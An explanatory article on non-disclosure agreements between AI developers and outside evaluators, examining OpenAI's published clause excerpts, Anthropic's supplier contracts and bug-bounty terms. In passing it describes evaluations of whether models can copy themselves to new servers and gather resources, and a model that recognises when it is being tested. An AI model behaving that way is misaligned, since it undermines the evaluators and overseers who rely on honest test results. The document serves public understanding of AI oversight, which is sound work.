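# Non-disclosure agreements between AI companies and external evaluators

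## Why outside testing of AI models involves secrets

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which one or more parties promise to keep specified information secret and to use it only for an agreed purpose. In the AI industry, developers (the companies that build AI models, also known as AI labs) usually require one from any outside organisation that tests a model before its release or reads internal records about it. Developers have reason to invite outside testing because a company that grades its own models has an interest in passing them, and outside specialists sometimes know more than its staff about subjects such as pathogens. But outsiders can check only what the developer shows them, and much of the information they need for a good check is also what a competitor or thief would most want. An NDA is the usual legal means of protecting that information when it is shared.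 Its terms also affect customers, insurers and governments, who can learn from the evaluator only what the contract allows it to tell them.

The developers that appear most in this history are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A handful of specialist organisations do much of the outside testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that began as a team inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its founder, Beth Barnes, said in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024) that its purpose is to keep dangerous AI developments from taking the world by surprise. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models. SecureBio, also a non-profit, measures how far a model could help someone misuse biology, and Irregular, a commercial security company, tests how well models can attack computer systems. The UK and US governments have their own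 testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both originally named "AI Safety Institute".

### What evaluators do, and how much they need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models or of the organisations that run them. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of a company's records, technology and claims by a qualified party. The audits it proposes for leading AI companies would draw on deep access to non-public information.

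Many of the evaluations behind NDAs concern dangerous capabilities. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview from June 2023, Barnes explained how her team ran them. The team thinks through the easiest way a model could cause a catastrophe, picks out the hardest steps, and turns them into tasks, such as using a credit card to set up a server that runs a copy of the model. It gives the model each task, watches how it fails, and considers whether slightly better tools or instructions would have let it succeed. If so, the team supplies them and tries again. The team wants an upper bound on what the model can do because, after release, many more people will have much more time to find ways to draw out its abilities.

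An evaluator who sees only what an ordinary user sees is badly placed to find that upper bound. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort the access that a developer can give into four kinds:

- Black-box access: the evaluator writes inputs and reads the outputs. Someone who puts a fixed set of questions about dangerous chemistry to a model, and counts how many it answers correctly, needs no more than this.
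- Grey-box access: the evaluator also sees some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. With those probabilities an evaluator can adjust a prompt step by step towards the wording most likely to produce a harmful answer.
- White-box access: the evaluator can inspect everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. An evaluator might fine-tune on a few harmful examples to find out whether an ability that safety training seemed to remove is still there.
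- Outside-the-box access: the evaluator receives information about how the company built and uses the model, such as code, training data or the results of internal tests. An auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group of people wrote the training examples knows which social biases to test for.

Outside-the-box access can accompany any of the other three. Casper and colleagues also describe de facto white-box access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model through the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights.

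People disagree about how much the deeper kinds of access add. Google told European legislators in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as checking inputs against outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They argue mainly that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot show that none does. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters its users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal state represents a user as conservative or liberal. If it does not, that is much stronger evidence that this kind of flattery will not occur. They concede that such methods are imperfect and still under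 development, but the general argument is hard to fault. It also implies that confidentiality becomes harder to protect as tests improve, because each improvement gives outsiders more of the developer's valuable information.

### What each side wants to hide

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists the developer's secrets, starting with the weights. A leading model costs at least tens of millions of dollars to train, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Next are the architecture (the model's internal structure) and the training methods. By one estimate the paper cites, improvements in algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learned a developer's latest techniques would save a great deal of money. Some of this information can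 leak indirectly. Researchers have worked out one of the dimensions of a commercial model's architecture using only the output probabilities that grey-box access provides.

Developers also guard the details of their safeguards, since knowing how a filter works makes it easier to get round. They are more careful still with helpful-only models, which are trained to answer any request. Evaluators want these models because refusals don't get in the way of measuring what they can do. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) places a model's capabilities, the evaluation timeline and the developer's name at the most restricted end of its scale. The timeline gives a fair idea of when a model will be released. METR also warns its staff against confirming that they do not have access to a particular model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models they do have access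 to.

A broadly drafted NDA covers all of these secrets, though some are better justified than others. Stolen weights could harm the public as well as the company. But according to Bucknall and colleagues, a developer may also keep its training data private to avoid liability for copyright infringement, or stay vague about which version of a model it submitted so that it can test a cautious version and sell a more permissive one.

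Evaluators also have secrets to keep from developers. If test questions get into a model's training data, the model may score well because it has seen the answers, which makes the test useless. Evaluators usually access an unreleased model through the developer's servers, where the developer could record every question. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of problems and held back their fully private set. Another reason for secrecy is that questions about weapons or hacking may themselves be dangerous.

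Scoring methods need protection for a different reason, which is that a developer who knows them could cheat. Bucknall and colleagues give the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example. Volkswagen knew the official test procedure in such detail that its software could recognise when a car was being tested and switch on the full emission controls only then. An AI developer could cheat more easily, since it generally knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

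However, an evaluator's secrecy can make its tests less effective. In *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), Anthropic described ARC's tests of its models and wrote that it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about ARC's approach beforehand. Anthropic is an interested party, and a test becomes less independent the more the developer helps to shape it. The technical point is still reasonable, because most of the expertise in getting a model to perform at its limit was inside the companies.

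### The parts of an NDA

NDAs long predate AI, and their basic form varies little between industries. Northern Ireland's official guide for businesses, *Non-disclosure agreements*, distinguishes a one-way NDA, where only one side shares information and the other agrees to keep it confidential, from a mutual NDA, where both sides share information and agree to keep it confidential. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Non-Disclosure Agreements* contains a model text for each. A one-way agreement in the developer's favour does not require the developer to keep an evaluator's private test questions confidential.

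The parties then have to define the confidential information. They can limit it to documents that the developer marks as secret, or extend it to everything the evaluator learns during the work, which may include the evaluator's own results. The *Non-disclosure agreements* guide advises companies to state the purpose for which the recipient may use the information, restrict copying, and settle who owns any intellectual property resulting from the exchange. If the agreement allows use only for measuring a model's hacking ability, the evaluator could not use what it learned to advise an investor, even if it disclosed no secret.

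NDAs normally exclude information that the recipient already knew or that is already public. According to Dennemeyer's *How to craft an effective CDA* (a CDA, or confidential disclosure agreement, is another name for an NDA), the owner of the information will typically accept these exceptions if the recipient can prove that they apply. That could be hard to prove for an evaluator that tests several developers' models and keeps notes on all of them.

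In 2005, the UK Patent Office's *Confidentiality and Confidential Disclosure Agreements (CDA)* gave two to five years as the typical duration of such agreements. *Non-disclosure agreements*, on the Scottish government's advice site mygov.scot, notes that the parties may keep some things secret forever, such as know-how that can't be patented. If an evaluator must wait even two years to publish a finding about a model's dangers, the developer will usually have replaced the model by then.

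If the recipient breaks the promise, the owner can sue. Under American law, courts may order the recipient to stop, award damages for the loss, and add punitive damages in wilful cases, according to UpCounsel's *Trade Secret Agreement Clauses and Legal Protections*. These remedies apply to trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. None of the remedies makes the information secret again. Anyone can copy leaked model weights without limit, so the threat of a lawsuit protects them only if it prevents the leak.

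### Who is bound, and what they may still say

A contract binds only the parties to it. When a developer and an evaluator sign an NDA, the evaluator's employees and subcontractors have not personally promised anything, so the evaluator needs further agreements with each of them. The evaluator has its own liability to consider. According to the *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, a company that receives another's secret under licence could be liable if one of its employees discloses it, even by accident.

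Beyond the paperwork, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives every non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know whose model it is. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model wrote. New employees practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock questioning, and METR logs slips and near-misses. The developer sees little of this directly and must largely trust METR to do it.

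An NDA differs from a non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement clauses by threatening to take away shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised, dropped the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it.

An evaluator under an ordinary NDA can still criticise a developer using public information. METR instructs its staff to base any comment about a developer on public information alone. It also tells them to avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no lab has anything close to a certain capability. Because the speaker may have seen unreleased models, listeners could infer something about those models from such a remark, even if the speaker meant only to repeat public reports. Evaluators who take their promises seriously will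 therefore say less than the contract allows.

### The first tests, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. By the model's release in March 2023, OpenAI had engaged more than 50 experts, in fields from nuclear risk to education, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet do so.

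ARC had access to several early versions of the model but not the final one, and it could not fine-tune any of them. Barnes said that a person acted as the model's web browser and followed its instructions on where to click. Sometimes a person chose the best of several answers, or corrected a mistake that fine-tuning would probably have removed, to see whether the model could then finish the task. These workarounds were sensible, but OpenAI wrote in the report that ARC would have to repeat the work on the final version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the model on sale.

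ARC ran similar tests on Anthropic's Claude. In a 2024 post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked readers not to regard either exercise as an audit. Both took place entirely under NDA, and METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that the results would influence the decision to release. METR's account is more credible because it is unusual for an evaluator to volunteer such limits on its own best-known work.

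Others complained in the same year that evaluators had too little access. Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that, as far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of the leading models had involved black-box access and little else beyond summary documents. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, it reported that UK AISI had tested a near-final version and that METR had done an "initial exploration". A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, suggested that UK AISI's access had probably been as shallow as possible, because Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned it. Nobody outside the arrangement could check this inference from Anthropic's silence, because the terms of access were unpublished.

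Access has grown since then. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and published an account of the results, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. In February 2026 METR wrote that the developers it works with sometimes give it access to non-public models and proprietary information. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluators and so have a stake, report that testing by the two government institutes has found safety problems that developers fixed before release. They add that developers who share non-public information typically do so under custom contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

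## What the agreements say, clause by clause

OpenAI appears to be the only leading developer that has published any part of its contracts with evaluators. An appendix to its post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (19 November 2025) contains three passages, a few hundred words in all, which OpenAI calls illustrative excerpts from its agreements on testing models before release. One passage starts after omitted text, and none defines "Supplier Work Product", an important term.

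The passages also seem to come from more than one agreement. OpenAI headed two of them "Confidential Information" (the confidentiality clause) and "Research Publications" (the publication clause), and both call the evaluator "Supplier". The remaining passage (the exceptions paragraph) has no heading and lists exceptions to a duty of secrecy. It calls the evaluator "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" and has a different rule on publication. Outsiders can't tell which evaluator signed which wording, or whether any of them negotiated better terms, so the excerpts are good evidence of what OpenAI asks for but weaker evidence of what METR or Apollo Research agreed to.

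### What counts as confidential

The confidentiality clause covers any information about OpenAI's business, finances, products, customers, suppliers, technology or research that the evaluator receives or gains access to while doing the work. It also covers the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI does not have to mark information as secret for the clause to apply. If an engineer mentions a launch date on a call, the evaluator must keep it as confidential as a written plan.

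Work product is the most important item on that list. In a services contract, the term normally means whatever the supplier produces for the client. Here that would include test results, transcripts of the model's answers and the evaluator's report, and it might include test questions written for the job. All work product counts as OpenAI's confidential information, even though the evaluator made it, so the evaluator cannot reveal without permission whether it found a model dangerous or safe.

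Because the terms are confidential, an evaluator needs OpenAI's consent to tell readers whether OpenAI could have stopped its report, which makes the report's independence harder to judge. OpenAI eased this problem by publishing the excerpts, since the clause does not apply to information that is already public. But an evaluator that confirmed its own contract contained one of these passages would arguably still be disclosing a term.

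The publication clause also defines non-public models as every version and snapshot (a copy of the model saved at one point in its development) that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. The outputs of those models are confidential, and so is any work product the evaluator created or discovered by using them. When OpenAI releases a model, only the exact snapshot it releases stops being non-public. Earlier snapshots remain non-public, even if they had the same name and behaved almost identically. A model that only selected customers can use presumably remains non-public too.

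This matters because evaluators often test several snapshots. According to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI developers on safety, OpenAI gave the evaluators of GPT-5.5 both early snapshots and the final launch candidates. Results from the early snapshots would stay within the definition after the launch.

The confidentiality clause also bars the evaluator from using the information, even in private, "commercially or otherwise", except to perform its services for OpenAI. Suppose the evaluator reads a model's hidden chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer, and works out how the model recognises that it is being tested. Read literally, the clause forbids the evaluator to use that insight to design a better test for another developer's model, even if it never reveals the source. A research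 organisation that learns by comparing models would find this hard to obey, because people cannot set aside what they have learned, and OpenAI would find a breach hard to detect.

Finally, the evaluator must take all reasonably necessary steps to protect the information and enforce procedures against leaks. The evaluator chooses the procedures, and METR's codenames and access limits would be one way to comply.

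### Permission to publish

The publication clause gives some of this back. The evaluator may use its work product for research, academic publication, science or education. According to the clause, the evaluator either "retains" this right or receives it from OpenAI as a licence, which suggests that evaluators own their results under some agreements and OpenAI owns them under others. Three conditions apply:

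- The use must not be commercial.
- It must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has expressly allowed this in writing beforehand.
- The evaluator must submit the work to OpenAI and obtain its written approval before any publication or disclosure.

The ban on commercial use is awkward for a commercial evaluator such as Irregular. A published report on a well-known model also advertises the firm that wrote it, and the excerpt gives no test for when a use becomes commercial.

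The requirement of written approval gives OpenAI an approval right, meaning a contractual power to forbid publication. This is much stronger than a right to see a draft and comment on it. An evaluator needs OpenAI's approval even if the draft contains no secrets, and may not publish if OpenAI never replies.

If the two passages that use the word "Supplier" belong to the same contract, the evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to publish any of its work. The confidentiality clause makes all work product confidential, and the publication clause forbids the evaluator to disclose confidential information without advance permission.

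OpenAI's blog post says it uses this power to check that publications are accurate and reveal nothing confidential, and that it aims to enable work that advances the understanding of safety. It lists METR's and Irregular's reports on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1 as examples of work it approved. These aims are sensible, but the published excerpts don't hold OpenAI to them. If OpenAI refused to approve an accurate report only because it was embarrassing, the evaluator could cite the blog post but nothing in the excerpts.

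The exceptions paragraph is more permissive. It lifts the duty of secrecy from information in a noncommercial research or academic publication if OpenAI has approved the information in writing, or if the information results from a version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available. Under this wording, an evaluator can test the public version and publish the results without asking OpenAI for approval. The paragraph states that the exemption does not extend to results or outputs from versions that were never generally available.

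OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute fit this more permissive wording. In the institute's July 2025 survey, reproduced in *Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that evaluators could publish without prior approval if they ran their evaluations independently on the deployed model. Results from pre-release testing were under NDA and needed approval. OpenAI gave the same account for GPT-5 in the institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), and again for GPT-5.5 in July 2026.

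These answers can be reconciled with the stricter publication clause, which applies to "Supplier Work Product". A test that an evaluator chooses to run on a released model, outside the contract, is probably not work product. But if OpenAI paid for a follow-up test of the released model, the results probably would be work product, and the evaluator would need approval to publish them.

### Exclusions, time limits and legal demands

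The confidentiality clause has the usual exclusions for information that is public or that the evaluator already had. It also excludes information received from someone entitled to share it. The evaluator must be able to show what it already had. For example, an evaluator that found a way around OpenAI's safeguards by testing a public model in January, then signed the contract in March, would want dated records of the January work.

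The exceptions paragraph has similar exclusions and adds one for information that the evaluator developed independently, using people who had no access to OpenAI's proprietary information. A large company can meet this condition by keeping two teams apart, but a small evaluator may not have a second team that understands the tests and has not worked on the OpenAI project.

The exceptions paragraph also ends the duty of secrecy two years after each piece of information is disclosed, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. It is unclear when the two years start for something the evaluator discovered for itself, because OpenAI never disclosed it. The period might start when OpenAI gave access to the model or when the model produced the revealing output.

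The trade-secret exception would cover much of what OpenAI cares about most, such as the model's architecture and training methods. It is less clear whether it covers a finding about what a model can do. A method of defeating a safety filter that OpenAI still uses has more value as a secret than the abilities of a two-year-old model, which may have little. An evaluator that guessed wrong would find out only when OpenAI sued, so a cautious one would ask permission anyway.

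The confidentiality clause has no time limit, at least in the part that OpenAI published.

The exceptions paragraph allows the evaluator to disclose information when the law or a court order requires it. The evaluator must first make diligent efforts to limit what it discloses and to obtain confidential treatment or a protective order, which is a court's restriction on who may see the material. It must also let OpenAI take part in the proceeding, so OpenAI would learn of a court order for test results and could argue against it. The two other passages contain no such provision, but a private contract cannot excuse anyone from obeying a court.

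### A worked example

To see the practical effect of these clauses, suppose OpenAI gives an evaluator access to a snapshot of a model on 2 March 2026. On 20 March the evaluator finds that the snapshot can break into a common type of industrial control system without human help. On 12 May OpenAI releases a different, later snapshot of the same model to the public. OpenAI has not approved any publication or published the finding itself.

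The table gives the evaluator's position under each excerpt taken alone.

| | Publication clause | Confidentiality clause | Exceptions paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026: publish the March finding | Only with written approval | No | Only with written approval |
| June 2026: publish the March finding | Only with written approval | No | Only with written approval |
| June 2026: publish a new test of the May release | Approval needed if the test is part of the contract work | No, if the test is part of the contract work | Yes, in a noncommercial research publication |
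| June 2028: publish the March finding | Only with written approval | No | Yes, unless it is a trade secret |
| Tell a regulator about the March finding unasked | Only with written approval | No | No, until two years have passed |

The May release does not let the evaluator publish the March finding, because the March snapshot never became public. In June, the evaluator can repeat the test on the released version. If the ability is still there, the exceptions paragraph lets the evaluator publish that fact without asking. It still cannot reveal that it found the ability in March or that it told OpenAI before the launch, which readers would want to know when judging whether OpenAI released the model responsibly.

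Suppose the released version does not have the ability, perhaps because OpenAI fixed the problem after hearing from the evaluator. That would be a good outcome, but the public would not learn that the earlier snapshot was dangerous. This matters for safety even if no customer used that snapshot, because developers use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad internal deployment. So its staff may already be using a snapshot like the one being tested.

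Under a strict reading, the repeat test itself could also breach the confidentiality clause, which forbids the evaluator to use confidential information for anything except its services to OpenAI. The evaluator knows what to look for only because of its confidential work in March. Nothing in OpenAI's public account suggests that it reads the clause this strictly, and its survey answers point towards a looser reading.

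By June 2028, more than two years have passed since the evaluator obtained its result, whichever starting date a court would choose. The exceptions paragraph then allows the evaluator to publish the finding if it is not a trade secret. But the paragraph begins with a statement that it does not grant "any right or license", so if OpenAI owns the original report, the evaluator could describe what it found but might still need permission to reprint the report. The publication clause applies however much time has passed, because the March snapshot remains a non-public model until OpenAI releases it.

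The agreement restricts disclosure to regulators as much as disclosure to the public. The publication clause requires approval for any "publication or disclosure", which includes a private letter to a government office. The confidentiality clause forbids disclosure to "others" and has no exception for public authorities. The exceptions paragraph permits disclosures that the law requires, but not voluntary warnings. Answering an informal request from an official would probably not qualify either, since the evaluator could lawfully decline. Whistleblower laws may override the contract in some of these cases.

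Read literally, the exceptions paragraph also has an odd result for the released version. It exempts information included in a research or academic publication, so an evaluator that repeats its test in June may publish its findings but has a less certain right to tell only the regulator. A private warning would be safer than publication if the findings would help attackers.

### What the excerpts leave out

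The published excerpts do not cover several matters that an evaluator would want to settle, though other parts of the contracts may.

The excerpts include no promise by OpenAI to protect what an evaluator gives it, including any promise to keep test questions and scoring methods secret or out of training data. The terms "Disclosing Party" and "Receiving Party" in the exceptions paragraph may come from a mutual agreement, which would bind OpenAI too. OpenAI does offer evaluators zero data retention, under which it does not store their inputs or the model's answers. It told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that this is available on request where technically feasible, and that with some new models it is not feasible before release. That statement gives an evaluator less security than a contractual duty would.

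The excerpts also set no deadline for approval. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous access any evaluator had to GPT-5.5 before release was between two and three weeks. People deciding whether to use a model want the results around the time of its release. OpenAI could take three months to approve a report without breaking any term in the excerpts, but by then the report would have lost much of its value. Other contracts often solve this by treating silence as consent after a fixed number of days, but the excerpts contain no such term.

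The excerpts also do not limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse, require it to give reasons, or provide for anyone to settle a disagreement. They do not allow the evaluator to announce that OpenAI refused permission or removed a passage. The terms of the agreement and the work product are both confidential, so an evaluator that publicly complained about a refusal would risk a breach by explaining the dispute. Proposals for standard terms address several of these gaps.

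The most serious omission is that no excerpt allows an evaluator to warn a government, another developer or the operator of a threatened system on its own initiative, however urgent the danger. This matters less when a government institute is testing the same model and may find the problem itself. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, both tested GPT-5.5 before its release. But each institute covers only some subjects, and an evaluator's special skill may let it find something the institutes missed.

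Developers can choose to let outside parties share their findings. In May 2026 Anthropic relaxed the confidentiality terms for partners in Glasswing, its programme that let selected organisations use the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws. The partners were users, not evaluators, but they too were learning about dangerous weaknesses under a promise of secrecy. According to Techzine, Anthropic now lets them share findings with security teams, regulators, maintainers of open-source software and the media. Anthropic said that there had never been a specific Glasswing NDA and that partners had asked for confidentiality themselves because they did not want to become targets for attackers.

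Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* quotes a letter of complaint that the American congressman Josh Gottheimer sent to Anthropic before the change. He wrote that no entity should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. His argument applies at least as well to evaluators, whose main job is to look for dangers.

The excerpts also contain no promise not to criticise OpenAI and no ban on working for its competitors.

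### Anthropic's published contracts

Anthropic does not appear to have published any agreement written for evaluators. It has published two general contracts for people and companies that do work for it, and neither mentions evaluation. They are still useful for comparison because they contain the terms Anthropic starts from when it buys services.

Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) is for companies. Its duty of confidentiality is mutual and protects the supplier's "Background IP", meaning intellectual property the supplier already owned or developed independently. An evaluator's existing set of test questions would normally qualify, so Anthropic would have to keep it secret, which is more than OpenAI promises in its excerpts. However, if the supplier includes its own material in something it delivers, or if Anthropic needs that material to use what was delivered, Anthropic receives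 a permanent licence to copy, adapt and distribute the material in connection with the work. An evaluator would therefore do well to leave its test questions out of its report.

Anthropic owns everything the supplier creates or discovers under the agreement, and all deliverables are Anthropic's confidential information. No clause lets the supplier publish. In the worked example, the March finding would stay secret in April, in June and in 2028, because the duty of confidentiality survives the end of the contract and has no expiry date. The supplier may disclose information when a court or other government authority compels it to, but must first notify Anthropic if the law allows.

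Some of the smaller provisions would also affect an evaluator:

- It could not share Anthropic's confidential information with another provider of language models without consent. That would rule out using a rival's model to grade transcripts of Claude's answers.
- Neither side could make a public statement about the agreement without the other's written approval. This binds Anthropic too, so the supplier could stop Anthropic from advertising the arrangement.
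- For most breaches, each side's liability is limited to the fees under the contract. The limit does not apply to breaches of confidentiality, so a serious leak could bankrupt a small non-profit.

Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) is for individual consultants, and its secrecy terms are milder. It defines confidential information as information that comes from Anthropic and is either identified as confidential or obviously so. The definition does not expressly include the consultant's own results, although Anthropic owns any discoveries that result from the work. The duty of confidentiality expires five years after the agreement takes effect, with no exception for trade secrets. The agreement limits each side's liability to the amount Anthropic owes the consultant for the work.

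The consultant agreement is stricter about competitors. While it lasts, and for up to six months afterwards, the consultant may not provide services or do similar work for any other leading AI company; those it names include OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and xAI. A biologist who helps several developers test their models would have to give up the other clients for a time to sign it. If many developers used such a clause, each would have fewer experts to draw on, and fewer experts could compare different companies' models.

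Anthropic's main evaluators probably do not work under either contract in its published form. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's evaluators may publish independently after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text. The institute recorded this arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later for Claude Opus 4.7. The standard supplier contract gives no such right, so evaluators must have a separate agreement or changes to the standard one. Those terms, which are not public, would show whether Anthropic can forbid publication or only remove secrets.

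Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers severe risks from its models, has sections on redactions and on the selection, timing and access of external reviewers. These reviewers examine the company's risk reports, which is a broader task than testing one model. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic, the policy has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic set these rules for itself, and a reviewer's duty of secrecy would still depend on whatever contract the reviewer signs.

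### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

No evaluator contract from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI appears to be public. Outsiders rely mainly on the companies' survey answers and the documents they publish with their models.

Google DeepMind reported giving evaluators the least freedom to publish. The Future of Life Institute listed possible arrangements, and the only one recorded for Gemini 3.1 Pro is that the company wrote its own summary of the evaluators' findings. Google DeepMind has the final say over what goes into that summary. For the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Future of Life Institute recorded that evaluators handed over their analyses, raw data and evaluation materials, and that the company's own experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. Google DeepMind did not name those evaluators. It says it does not log or keep evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs, to protect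 the evaluators' intellectual property, but this offers less protection to evaluators that have to hand over their materials afterwards.

Meta named several outside organisations that worked on its Muse Spark model in 2026, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio. The Future of Life Institute found no information on whether these organisations could publish independently. Meta summarised Apollo Research's findings in its own report.

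xAI's position has changed from one survey to the next. In July 2025 it answered that it had commissioned no independent testing before release. Later that year, for Grok 4, it told the Future of Life Institute that unnamed evaluators had tested the model and could publish after company review or possible redaction. For Grok 4.1, the institute found no details of outside testing in the company's documentation.

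xAI's website does have detailed terms for business customers, now in the name of SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). They are not an evaluator agreement, but they could bind an outsider who tests a released model through an ordinary business account. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), performance information about the services is confidential without any marking, and so are test features that the company has not made public. The duty lasts for five years after the contract ends, and longer for trade secrets. Read literally, this could make a customer's benchmark score for a public Grok model confidential. The customer owns the model's answers, however, so it could argue that it is free to publish a score calculated from them.

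Independent testing of released models can therefore be more restricted than it seems, as can bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute compared the terms of these bounties. From April to June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single way to make GPT-5.5 answer five forbidden questions about biology. The NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, even though the model had already been released. OpenAI lets independent testers of deployed models publish their findings, but researchers who joined the programme gave up that freedom. Anthropic also requires an NDA for its private bounty programme, but lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they took part.

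Google's terms show that a bounty can work without so much secrecy. Its programme for AI products lets researchers decide when to disclose what they found, but they must give Google advance notice and may lose the reward if they publish in a way that puts users in immediate danger. Meta asks for reasonable time to investigate before any disclosure, and xAI requires silence until it has closed the report. But all three programmes cover products already in use, and Meta's and xAI's deal mainly with conventional security or privacy flaws. None gives researchers access to an unreleased model, so disclosure poses less risk to the companies.

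## The case for the NDA as the standard starting point

No developer appears to have published a full defence of its NDAs with evaluators. The reasons are scattered across blog posts, a government filing and the publications of the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) describes it as an "industry-supported non-profit", and its members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The basic argument is that evaluators need confidential information to do their job well, and that a promise of confidentiality is the least burdensome way to make a developer willing to share it.

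### Keeping a trade secret legally secret

A developer that explains its training methods to an evaluator without asking for a promise of confidentiality might not have taken the "reasonable measures" that the U.S. Code (2021) requires. It could then lose trade secret protection for those methods against everyone else.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) is a leading statement of the rule. The chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and it objected when the law let the agency disclose the data and use them to assess other companies' products. The Court said that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right. The data would still be useful to Monsanto after disclosure, but the Court considered this irrelevant because the right was valuable only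 while competitors lacked the information.

The data in that case concerned health, safety and the environment, and the Court accepted that such data could be trade secrets. Developers therefore have some basis for claiming that safety test results can be trade secrets too. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law explicitly assured companies that the EPA would keep their trade secrets confidential, and the Court held that breaking this assurance could entitle Monsanto to compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted before or after that period. The case concerned the US Constitution, not private contracts, but a developer's lawyer would still conclude that the developer should get a written promise of confidentiality before sharing data.

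A signed NDA is not always necessary for this purpose. Ius Mentis' *Legal protection of trade secrets* explains that a duty of confidence can also arise when the circumstances make clear that a relationship is confidential. An evaluator with a private login to an unreleased model would probably have such a duty without an NDA, but signing one makes the duty much easier to prove.

The trade-secret argument is weaker as a defence of OpenAI's approval right. To keep legal protection for its secrets, a developer needs the evaluator to protect them, but it does not need control over everything the evaluator writes. A report that a model can help a novice grow a virus need not reveal how the developer trained it. Developers worry that findings and secrets are hard to separate. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant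 control over what evaluators can publish because findings could reveal trade secrets. The concern has some merit, since even a test score for an unreleased model shows competitors what they will soon face, but that reason no longer applies once the model is on sale.

### Findings that would help an attacker

Google's *Response to the … Request for Information* (2025) urged the US government to oppose disclosure laws that would give adversaries a "roadmap" for getting round a model's protections. Google was writing about legislation, but an evaluator's report could do the same damage. If an evaluator finds a prompt that defeats a safety filter and publishes it, anyone can use the prompt until the developer fixes the filter.

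The most careful version of this argument is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from March 2025. It sorts information from biological safety tests by who should receive it:

| Audience | What they should generally receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the models tested, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations |
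| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and trusted researchers | Detailed methods, full descriptions of how an attack might work, and ways of enhancing the model's abilities |
| Those who need it to act, such as the developer, the evaluator or security agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test questions |

A specific weakness can be disclosed to a wider audience once the developer has fixed it or after a set period (the brief suggests 12 months).

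This is a good reason for secrecy whoever owns the information, but it covers only part of a typical report. The Forum would normally make the main findings and limitations public, whereas OpenAI's published clauses make all of the evaluator's work confidential unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. An NDA that followed the Forum's tiers would be much narrower.

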